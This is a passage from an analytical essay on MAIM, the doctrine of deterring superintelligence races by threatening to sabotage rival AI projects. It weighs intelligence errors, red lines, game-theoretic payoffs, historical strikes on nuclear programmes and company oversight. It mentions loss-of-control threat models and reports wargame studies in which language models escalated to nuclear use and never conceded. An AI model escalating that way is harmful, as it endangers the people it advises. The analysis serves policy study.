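Arnold gives an example of each kind of mistake. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new model design.

The reliability of a warning depends on both the quality of the intelligence and how common real bids for dominance are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids, and that an intelligence service flags 80% of the real ones and 20% of the harmless ones.

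| | Real bid | Harmless project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged projects, about 31%, are real bids. A leader who attacked every flagged project would hit 180 harmless ones and still miss 20 real bids. The service judges four projects in five correctly, but most of its warnings are false because harmless projects far outnumber real bids.

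The chance that a flagged project is a real bid for dominance depends heavily on what share of suspicious projects are real bids, which nobody knows. That chance is about 4% if the share is 1%, and about 80% if it is half. Two advisers could read the same report and reach opposite conclusions because one already believed that the rival wanted to dominate and the other did not.

A second source of evidence would reduce false alarms. If it is just as accurate and its errors are independent, it would also flag 64 of the 80 real bids but only 36 of the 180 harmless projects, so a project that both sources flag would be real 64% of the time. However, waiting for both sources to agree would miss 36 of the original 100 real bids. In practice, the two sources' errors would also often coincide. Satellite images and electricity records both measure size, for instance, so a large but harmless data centre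 would look suspicious in both.

Whether a leader should act on a 31% chance depends on what is at stake. Let r be the chance that the project is real, s the chance that sabotage stops it, L the loss if a real bid succeeds, and W the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Sabotage is worth attempting if

r × s × L > W

L has to be a little over three times W if sabotage is certain to work, and about six and a half times W if it works half the time. A leader who expected permanent subjugation might accept those odds, even though the project was probably harmless. Leaders who believe a lead would be decisive are therefore likely to demand less evidence.

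The escalation ladder is useful here because a government with no milder options might launch a missile strike too readily or never respond at all. A 31% chance easily justifies more spying or a demand for an explanation, since W is small for both, and it may justify covert interference with a training run. A missile strike needs much better evidence.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a threat works only if holding back makes a government safer. In the example, holding back cuts a government's chance of being attacked from 80% to 20%. If the intelligence service were less accurate, and flagged 60% of real bids and 40% of harmless projects, holding back would cut that chance only from 60% to 40%. A government that expected its rival to attack harmless projects nearly as often as real bids would have little reason to hold back.

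### Where to draw the line

Better intelligence would not settle which activities ought to provoke sabotage. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists seven conditions for deterrence. Besides the usual requirements of capability, credibility, communication and a severe enough penalty, the rival must care about its losses and gains, it must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing the red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main problem is that it lacks a clear red line that states can monitor.

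Abecassis illustrates deterrence with American policy on Taiwan. The United States deliberately leaves its response to a Chinese invasion uncertain, but the implicit red line is a large-scale attack, which nobody could miss. China could still advance by steps too small to justify a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, and Abecassis sees the same problem with AI. AI systems already help researchers build better AI systems, and each new model helps a little more. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence.

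Hendrycks has proposed a definite threshold: thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. A government could claim that its research was not "fully" automated by keeping a few scientists to approve decisions that the AI systems had in effect already made. Abecassis also objects that a threshold at the start of a recursion, when AIs begin developing better AIs, comes as late as possible. By then the rival has everything it needs, and may be close to turning ordinary research tools into a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

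Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, creates other problems. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. Developers rarely acquire these one at a time, because a model that is better at programming in general will probably also be better at finding software flaws and at AI research. Developers also cannot predict exactly how good the next model will be, and a model's abilities can grow after testing when they train it further or connect it to better tools. The threshold for cyberattack may already be out of date, since Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

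Defining a red line by a test score would make it more precise. But as one participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* pointed out, the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. A developer could keep a model's official score just under the limit while improving any capability the test didn't measure. Other participants worried that a limit set too early might prohibit useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing. Several said they would rather have mandatory reporting than a fixed threshold.

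Abecassis proposes moving the red line much further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Rivals can observe both, and attacks on them are more likely to succeed. He concedes that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also differ from MAIM, which allows states to keep developing AI for ordinary purposes, because it would deter them from building frontier AI at all.

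| Possible red line | What a rival could observe | How a state could creep past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Very little without spies or inspectors | Keep a few people nominally in charge |
| A dangerous capability, such as expert-level virology | Test results, if the developer shares them | Add the capability after testing |
| A score on a particular test | The official score | Improve whatever the test does not measure |
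| The amount of compute in one place | Buildings, power supply and cooling | Divide the work among sites, or find methods that need fewer chips |
| The manufacture of advanced chips | Factories and specialised machinery | Expand by small steps, or build up a stock before the limit applies |

The table suggests a trade-off between how easily states can monitor something and how much reason they have to fear it. States can monitor chips and buildings fairly well, but most of these serve harmless purposes. Automated research gives states good reason for fear, but they can hardly monitor it from outside.

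Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. The law similarly requires people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word. States could start with a rough idea of what they would not tolerate and refine it through talks, or through mild sabotage if talks failed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some threats, such as a threat to act against "AGI", would be too vague to have much effect.

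*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate by Delaney, adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. No published rule states exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would do so. This is a significant concession because Delaney co-wrote one of the main critiques.

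These examples show that vague threats can deter, but in each of them both sides can see what has happened. Radar operators can track the jet, and everyone would notice if the grid failed. The uncertainty is about how much the threatened state will tolerate. With AI, the two sides may also disagree about whether anything has happened. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that discusses how the United States might deter attacks on its AI industry, recommends making red lines clear and keeping possible responses private. That is close to American policy on Taiwan and the opposite of leaving the red line vague and publishing the escalation ladder.

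### Would there be time to respond?

Even a well-chosen threshold is useless if the rival reaches superintelligence before anyone can react. Arnold raises the possibility of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. No government could discover a project, debate what to do and carry out sabotage in that time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence.

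Delaney notes that an intermediate speed of progress suits MAIM best. If progress is too fast, rivals have no time to act, and if it is too slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. A recursion lasting several months to a few years would create the danger and leave time to respond. MAIM therefore depends on a forecast about a process that nobody has observed. The forecast may well be right, but a careful government would want to check warnings that are wrong two times in three, and checking them would use up much of the time available to respond.

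Hendrycks and Khoja also answer that if a recursion turned out to be too late a threshold, states could agree on earlier ones and enforce them with inspections. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand those inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs a line it can monitor before it can make a useful threat, but it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it monitor the line.

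A state could avoid this circular problem by making refusal of inspection the red line. It would demand to inspect any data centre above a certain size and threaten the data centre if the owner refused, without having to prove what was inside. Abecassis considers a similar policy and warns that it would mean threatening facilities that may have nothing to do with dangerous AI. He calls such a threat apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. An inspection demand is still the more workable form of MAIM, because both sides would know whether an inspector had been let in.

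### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Sabotage is unlikely to end a well-funded project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move a training run elsewhere. It could also spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. Copies of a model would survive the loss of the machines that produced it.

Secretly corrupting a training run would probably achieve even less. Developers monitor a model's performance closely while they train it and save copies along the way. If they discover after two weeks that someone has tampered with the run, they can return to a copy saved before the attack, losing about two weeks' work. They would lose more if they didn't know when the tampering had begun.

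Stuxnet, the best-known act of cyber sabotage, did less damage than its reputation suggests. Abecassis puts the damage at about 11% of the centrifuges that the worm could have affected, well below the fifth that other accounts give. Destroying 11% of a developer's chips would extend a 100-day training run to about 112 days. To add six months, an attacker would have to destroy nearly two-thirds of the chips and prevent the developer from replacing any. The chips may also differ in design and belong to several companies, which would make a single cyberattack less effective. Operators could also limit the damage by switching off the power.

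Abecassis has watched players act out the rivalry in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. In these games, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Even missile strikes did not halt AI development altogether in the games he had seen. Abecassis admits that this is a small sample. The results also depend on what a game's designers assume sabotage can do.

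For now, though, the critics exaggerate how easily a project could recover. Delaney concedes that compute is very centralised and relatively easy to damage, and that dispersing or protecting it would take time, effort and money. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a developer who stopped to do this would lose ground to competitors. Delaney also suggests that China might plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or simply claim that it had. The United States would then hesitate to use the model for military purposes, even if its engineers found nothing wrong.

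A delay can be enough, because the danger of a lead comes from the gap between rivals. If the United States were six months ahead and sabotage delayed its project by six months, China would catch up. This is the best answer to the objection that sabotage only slows a project. It is less persuasive if both countries delay each other equally, since the gap would stay the same, or if the rival is too far behind to use the extra time. A delay also does not by itself prevent a loss of control, though it gives researchers longer to work on the problem if their governments let them.

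### Would a rival believe the threat?

The attacks most likely to stop a project are the ones a government is least likely to carry out. Delaney lists China's options in order of severity, from cyberattacks and cut cables, through assassinations and missile strikes, to exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States, where the electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a vast area. The nuclear explosion could set American AI back by years, but it would also be a nuclear attack on the United States, and no American president could be sure that a larger one would not follow. A threat to interfere with a training run is easy to believe, but the interference may cause only a short delay.

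According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States could deter even the milder attacks. Its official nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would treat China's threats as a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney suggest the United States could go further by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage while hardening and concealing its projects. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements.

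Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as proof that an ambiguous warning can deter. If the threat does deter, it presumably also deters a Chinese cyberattack on an American data centre. The example therefore helps to answer the objection about red lines but strengthens the objection about credibility.

Another obstacle is that governments today regard training an AI model as legitimate business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that appears harmless. They add that either might take the risk to avoid falling decisively behind, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. They compare this to the United States risking nuclear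 war over missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the danger, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But attitudes to nuclear weapons changed after Hiroshima, and a government may have to decide about superintelligence before it has seen anything comparable.

Both sides agree that a state could make its threat more believable by starting with mild sabotage and escalating slowly. Abecassis grants that this could show resolve, and Delaney largely agrees, although China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. But mild sabotage is usually secret, which makes it a poor signal. An engineer who finds a corrupted training run may blame a software bug, and even one who suspects sabotage may not know who did it or what provoked it. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM can work without the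 victim identifying the attacker. That may be true if the aim is to damage the project, but they also want early attacks to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. The attacker would have to reveal itself, at least privately, to send that message, and would then lose much of its protection against retaliation.

Delaney estimates how likely the whole sequence is if the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which together give about 25%. This is one analyst's judgement, and it is higher than the title of his earlier article with Wildeford might suggest, but it is well below what deterrence would need. In the earlier example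 of a state weighing a bid for dominance, sabotage needed a 70% chance of success even if rivals threatened heavy additional damage, and 90% if they did not.

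## Whether a threat of sabotage prevents war or brings it closer

According to MAIM, no government would dare to bid for dominance if its rivals could see and disable the project. That depends on whether one government chooses to race for superintelligence and whether a rival chooses to attack if it does. A threat frightening enough to deter the first government may be too dangerous for the rival to carry out.

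### A game with two decisions

Suppose that states A and B each choose between holding back and racing. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like Root's model of the rivalry. Each state gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced.

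Now suppose that B can sabotage A's project, and that A ends up with 0 if the sabotage works. Let q be the chance that it does. Leaving war aside, A prefers to hold back when

4 × (1 − q) < 3, or q > 1/4

A threat of sabotage with a little more than one chance in four of succeeding is enough to deter A. The threshold is this low because winning is worth only slightly more than restraint. If winning were worth 12 instead of 4, the sabotage would need a 75% chance of success. Deterrence also requires that failure leave A worse off than restraint would have. If sabotage merely put A back at 3, A would lose nothing by trying and no threat of this kind could deter it, which is essentially the objection Rehman and his RAND colleagues raised.

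B's decision comes once A is racing alone and B is too far behind to catch up. If B accepts this, it gets 1. Suppose that an attack is certain to stop A's project and restore B's payoff to 3, but has a chance w of starting a war, which B values at −20. Attacking is better when

3 × (1 − w) − 20 × w > 1, or w < 2/23

B should therefore attack only if the chance of war is below about 9%. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the limit falls to about 4.5%. If B still has time to join the race, it can get 2 without attacking, so even an attack certain to work is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 4%. This may be one reason great powers have usually chosen to catch up with rivals rather than sabotage them.

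The risk of war makes the threat more frightening but less believable. Suppose that A also values war at −20 and thinks an attack would have a 30% chance of starting one. Any chance of attack above 10% would then deter A. But B would be foolish to attack with a 30% risk of war, and A knows it. If the risk were only 5%, B would have good reason to attack, but A would hold back only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 20%. Kissinger made a similar complaint about massive retaliation. A can exploit the problem by promising to retaliate, which raises the risk of war above B's limit. B can respond by cultivating a reputation for recklessness, like Schelling's man with the nitroglycerin. Either tactic may work, but both make war more likely if one side misjudges the other.

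B's limit also depends on how bad it expects defeat to be. If B's leaders expect subjugation and value it at −10 instead of 1, they should attack even when the chance of war is as high as 57%. A government that believed this could easily convince its rival that its threats were serious, because it would be willing to risk war.

### Is restraint stable?

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, because the prize could be unlimited, sabotage may only delay a project, and each side decides for itself what counts as a provocation.

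Taken literally, this is wrong. If the risk of war is below the level B will accept and the sabotage is reliable enough, B's threat is believable and mutual restraint is stable. If the risk is above that level, B is bluffing and both states race, which is also stable. This result would not hold if the prize were infinitely valuable, but no government behaves as if it were, since that would mean accepting any risk of annihilation for the slightest chance of getting superintelligence.

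The critics are right that restraint would be fragile. Neither government could know the risk of war to within a few percentage points, and the two might estimate it differently. If A puts the risk at 15% and B puts it at 5%, A will conclude that B is bluffing and race, and B will attack. They may then end up at war even though each reasoned correctly from its own estimate. Restraint is also hard to restore once lost, because in this simple game neither state gains by dropping out of a race alone.

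*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, begins with a similar table, except that a state that holds back alone gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because even the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing is then worthwhile only against a rival that is also racing. They caution that only the order of the payoffs means much. If they are right about the new order, a slight chance of sabotage would be enough to persuade a government to hold back, so nobody would need to threaten missile strikes. The main danger would be a false belief that the other side had started to race, and a public threat to attack its laboratories could encourage that belief.

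### When leaders might choose preventive war

The fullest study of this question is by two RAND researchers. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables they use:

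- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well the various ways of preventing it would work
- what those methods would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think the first state to get it will stay ahead. It is smaller if AI spreads slowly, as electricity did.

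Clark points out that officials who are well informed about powerful AI may be more willing to attack. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which, as *Against racing to AGI* observes, works only if the main decision-makers already accept its premises. Persuading Washington and Beijing that a lead in AI would be decisive also gives them the best argument for preventive war. Rendall and colleagues think such a war is less likely for now because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, although this may also make them careless about losing control of AI.

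Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That seems plausible, since a state that has just acquired AGI has an advantage to protect and perhaps new weapons to protect it with. MAIM mainly concerns attacks by a state that is behind and strikes first to prevent a monopoly. It could still make a war to preserve a monopoly less likely by stopping any state from obtaining one.

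A war might also start less deliberately. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could make a crisis there harder to contain. They also worry that secret cyberattacks could lead both sides to expect to win, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already penetrated its systems. The milder forms of sabotage in MAIM require this kind of hidden access.

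### Threats or resilience

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM would make the rivalry more dangerous. Since nobody could be sure when a project had become a threat, they expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". In a later essay, Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction because it depends on constant readiness to strike first. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough might also be able to block the attack meant to stop it. The leader would then have a reason to hurry and its rival would have a reason to strike early, which is close to the reciprocal fear that Schelling described in 1958.

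Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself drives escalation, which they call "unavoidable" if states act rationally and take no cooperative measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly calls "extreme escalation" the typical outcome of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. On this view, limited sabotage could prevent a war.

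The reply is right that MAIM should be compared with an uncontrolled race and not with peace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, cannot say whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. But the reply assumes that governments already see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. According to Mazarr, neither the American nor the Chinese government does so far. American officials expect to stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. If that is still true, adopting MAIM today could create the fear that the doctrine is supposed to manage.

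The escalation ladder is meant to keep any conflict small, but the risks of small steps add up. Suppose each act of sabotage has a 2% chance of starting a war. That is well below B's limit of 9%, so each act looks worthwhile on its own. After five acts, the chance that one of them has started a war is almost 10%. A government that considered only the next step could therefore accept a total risk it would have rejected at the outset.

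Better security could also rule out milder forms of sabotage, especially if developers use their own AI systems to find and fix flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that has no means of sabotage left except missiles. It notices its rival hiding its work, wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most advanced system yet, and fires on it.

Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would gather good intelligence and keep up in AI development. The United States would also disperse, conceal and harden its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making the AI industry more resilient, drawing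 on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. This recommendation is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice not to fortify.

In the game, if hardening cut an attack's chance of success to 20%, B would attack only if the risk of war was below about 2%. Resilience would therefore make preventive war much less tempting, but it would also let the race continue, because a 20% chance of sabotage is too low to deter A. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small steps, none of them decisive. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear a sudden recursion that might escape control, which hardened data centres would do nothing to prevent. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends mostly on how fast AI would improve once it was doing its own research.

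### What past attacks delayed and what followed

Governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme, and have sometimes done so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as precedents for MAIM the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's programme. Germany never built a bomb, but the Allies were already at war with it, so the case doesn't show whether sabotage helps avoid war. North Korea now has nuclear weapons despite the sabotage.

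In the early 1960s, American officials studied ways of destroying China's nuclear facilities, and in 1963 they sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but Soviet leaders were not interested. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. The United States had not delayed the program, but no nuclear war followed, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. A State Department study had argued before the test that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. By that reasoning, the payoff from doing nothing in the game was tolerable. Leaders convinced that the bomb would give China permanent dominance might have chosen to attack.

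The closest precedent for threatening a nuclear-armed rival came in 1969, when Soviet officials hinted after border clashes that they might strike China's nuclear sites. The threat brought China to talks, as a supporter of MAIM would hope, but it also set off a nuclear scare in which China moved its leaders out of Beijing and put its forces on alert.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The raid closed off one route to a bomb, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam more determined to get one.

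Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months to two years, depending on the estimate. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and later installed many more. No war followed, but Iran built up its own cyber forces, and American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacks on U.S. banks. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, far more than Stuxnet had destroyed.

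In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that this had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire soon followed. Iran also suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which left outsiders knowing less about its programme. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. This may have delayed the programme further, but it also started a regional war. In March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Data centres are therefore already military targets, and some American analysts have urged their government to consider strikes on Chinese ones.

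These attacks gained time, but Iraq and Iran responded by making their programmes harder to monitor. In MAIM's favour, a delay of a year or two would matter more against an AI project months from success than it did against a nuclear programme that might take a decade. The record is much less useful for judging the risk of war, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

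According to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war, and Pakistan did not respond with a nuclear strike. This is mildly reassuring, but a few such outcomes cannot show that the risk is acceptably low. If an attack like this had a 9% chance of causing nuclear war, it would still end without one about 91% of the time.

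### Less time to decide

The risk of war after an act of sabotage depends heavily on how the victim interprets it. Kissinger and Schmidt wanted leaders to have more time for such judgements, but AI in military systems could leave them with less.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later, Arms Control Today described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so to process information faster. The two accounts may disagree less than they appear to, because Shanahan was referring to the formal systems for deciding on and ordering a launch. He thought AI would almost certainly enter the surrounding sensors, intelligence services and conventional weapons. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear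 command systems, and no simulation can capture how the whole network would behave in a crisis.

A mistake could spread through such a network. Software might misread a routine fault as a cyberattack. Another program could combine that warning with reports of troop movements, and a language model could then summarise both for a general. The general would see what looked like several pieces of evidence for an attack, although the most alarming one came from the original mistake. Shanahan worries particularly about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which gets worse when people are tired, frightened and short of time. Decision-makers might not know that AI had produced part of the assessment.

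Sabotage under MAIM could easily set off such a sequence. A large data centre may serve the armed forces as well as an AI laboratory. If a rival disabled it, the victim might suspect an attempt to blind its defences before a larger attack. Under a policy of launch on warning, its leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to launch. Sabotage that would be fairly safe if officials had a day to investigate could be much more dangerous if they had ten minutes, even if both presidents kept their governments' 2024 promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

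AI could also make false alarms less common. Shanahan accepts that it may improve early warning and help verify arms control agreements, but he thinks the danger of faster decisions with less human involvement probably outweighs these benefits.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. The experiments matter because officials may ask such models to draft options for them, even though no government proposes to let a model launch missiles.

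Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose their actions at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions did not have to match their announcements. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the choice had been changed.

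| Model | Share of its games with tactical nuclear use | Share reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because Gemini's 7% is a single game and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very aggressive action each time. It is more troubling for deterrence theory that threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and that conflicts sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible. None of the models made a concession, even when losing.

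GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear attack near the end, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. MAIM would impose a similar deadline on a government that thought its rival was weeks from superintelligence. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The games also had winners, which may have encouraged the models to treat a nuclear crisis as something to win.

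In a much larger study, models chose nuclear options less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came from researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, Wang's former company. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

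The models chose a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time, but nearly always as a threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro used nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Repetition explains part of the gap between the two studies. A model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them in about a quarter of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length in Payne's tournament. The rest of the gap probably comes from having an opponent that fights back.

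Jensen and colleagues also found the models unreliable. The five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. An official who received cautious advice could not assume that a colleague asking the same question would also receive it.

Users can make language models less aggressive in wargames. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated an earlier wargame in which one model plays eight countries over 14 simulated days. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and lowering the temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

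They tested only one small model, in a scenario that began peacefully, and the model still escalated somewhat under every setting. Their result does show that these tendencies are not fixed. But if a short instruction can make a model more cautious, another could presumably make it more aggressive, and a government would not know which instructions its rival was using.

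## Why a doctrine between states needs the companies

Deterrence theory treats states as the players, but private companies train the leading AI models, control most of the chips, and know far more about what they have built than any government does. Nuclear strategists rarely had this problem. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government ownership of the country's fissile material, and the firms that ran its bomb plants worked under government contract.

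### What a government cannot promise alone

If the United States promised China that it would not begin an intelligence recursion, US officials would need to know whether one had started in order to keep the promise. The laboratories' staff would have that information. Executives decide how much of the next model's development to hand over to the current model, and they can hand it over without releasing a product or constructing a building, so the US government might first learn of a breach from China.

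Companies would also be the targets of sabotage, so they would usually be the first to notice it. Even if its engineers recognised the sabotage, a company might keep quiet, especially if it was about to sell shares to the public. If China had meant the sabotage as a warning to the president, the president would never receive it. A company might instead accuse China publicly before the president had decided how to respond. In either case, an escalation ladder agreed between governments would be little use.

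A limit is also less likely to hold when more companies have to respect it. Ferguson estimates that about five companies are in the race, perhaps only two, and at most a dozen. If each independently has a 95% chance of respecting a limit for a year, the chance that all of them do is about 90% for two companies, 77% for five and 54% for twelve. One company's breach might also lead the others to follow.

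Kissinger and Allison warned in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that the companies were in a "gladiatorial struggle", and that national interests were "certain to be underweighted" when the companies traded risks against rewards. A company can underweight them without acting in bad faith. Suppose a training run would earn a company 10 but has a 1% chance of provoking an attack that would cost the company 200 and the country 5,000. The run looks worthwhile to the company because its expected loss is 2, but the country's expected loss is 50.

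Company and national interests can also diverge when a company wants more restraint than the government does, a case Kissinger and Allison did not discuss. In 2026 Anthropic objected to certain military uses of its models and asked for AI research limits that one of the president's main advisers opposed.

A doctrine between states doesn't require the companies' consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, governments pass laws that oblige the owners of private chemical plants to admit international inspectors. But the American chemical industry helped negotiators design the inspections, which made them more workable. A doctrine for AI would similarly need the companies' knowledge as well as their compliance, and although a government can compel compliance by law, it would struggle to get knowledge from people who don't want to share it.

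Ferguson also argues that détente between the superpowers would itself reduce the pressure on American firms to behave ruthlessly, which gives governments a reason not to wait for the companies.

### From sharing information to state ownership

In *The Age of AI*, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher insisted that AI should not be left to "any one constituency" (quoted in Gizmodo). This demand could mean almost anything from an occasional meeting to nationalisation.

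| Arrangement | What the company accepts | Does deterrence between states require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Telling officials about its best models, training plans and security breaches | Yes, including models it keeps internal |
| Security standards | Protecting its weights and networks to an agreed level | Depends on the strategy |
| Testing before release | Letting outsiders examine a model before it goes on sale | No |
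| Power to stop training | Halting a training run when the government orders it | Yes |
| State ownership | Handing over the laboratory | No |

A government needs the power to stop training because a threat has to influence whoever can comply with it. If China threatened an American data centre, and the president believed the threat and wanted to give way but had no legal means of halting the project, deterrence would fail. China could try to deter the company directly, since its owners would lose a building worth billions of dollars. But the company might expect the US government to protect it or pay for the damage, and the government would hardly treat a threat against a major American firm as a private matter.

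Testing before release mainly protects the public from misuse. It would do little to prevent a recursion, because a company could run one entirely on models it had never released. Testing before internal use would be more relevant. Security standards help prevent model theft, but MAIM's advocates want data centres to remain vulnerable to rival states, while Mazarr and others who favour resilience want the opposite.

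State ownership would make clear who was responsible, but it would also resemble the government-run bid for dominance that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage. A government can have the legal power to stop a laboratory without owning it, just as it can ground an airline's planes.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

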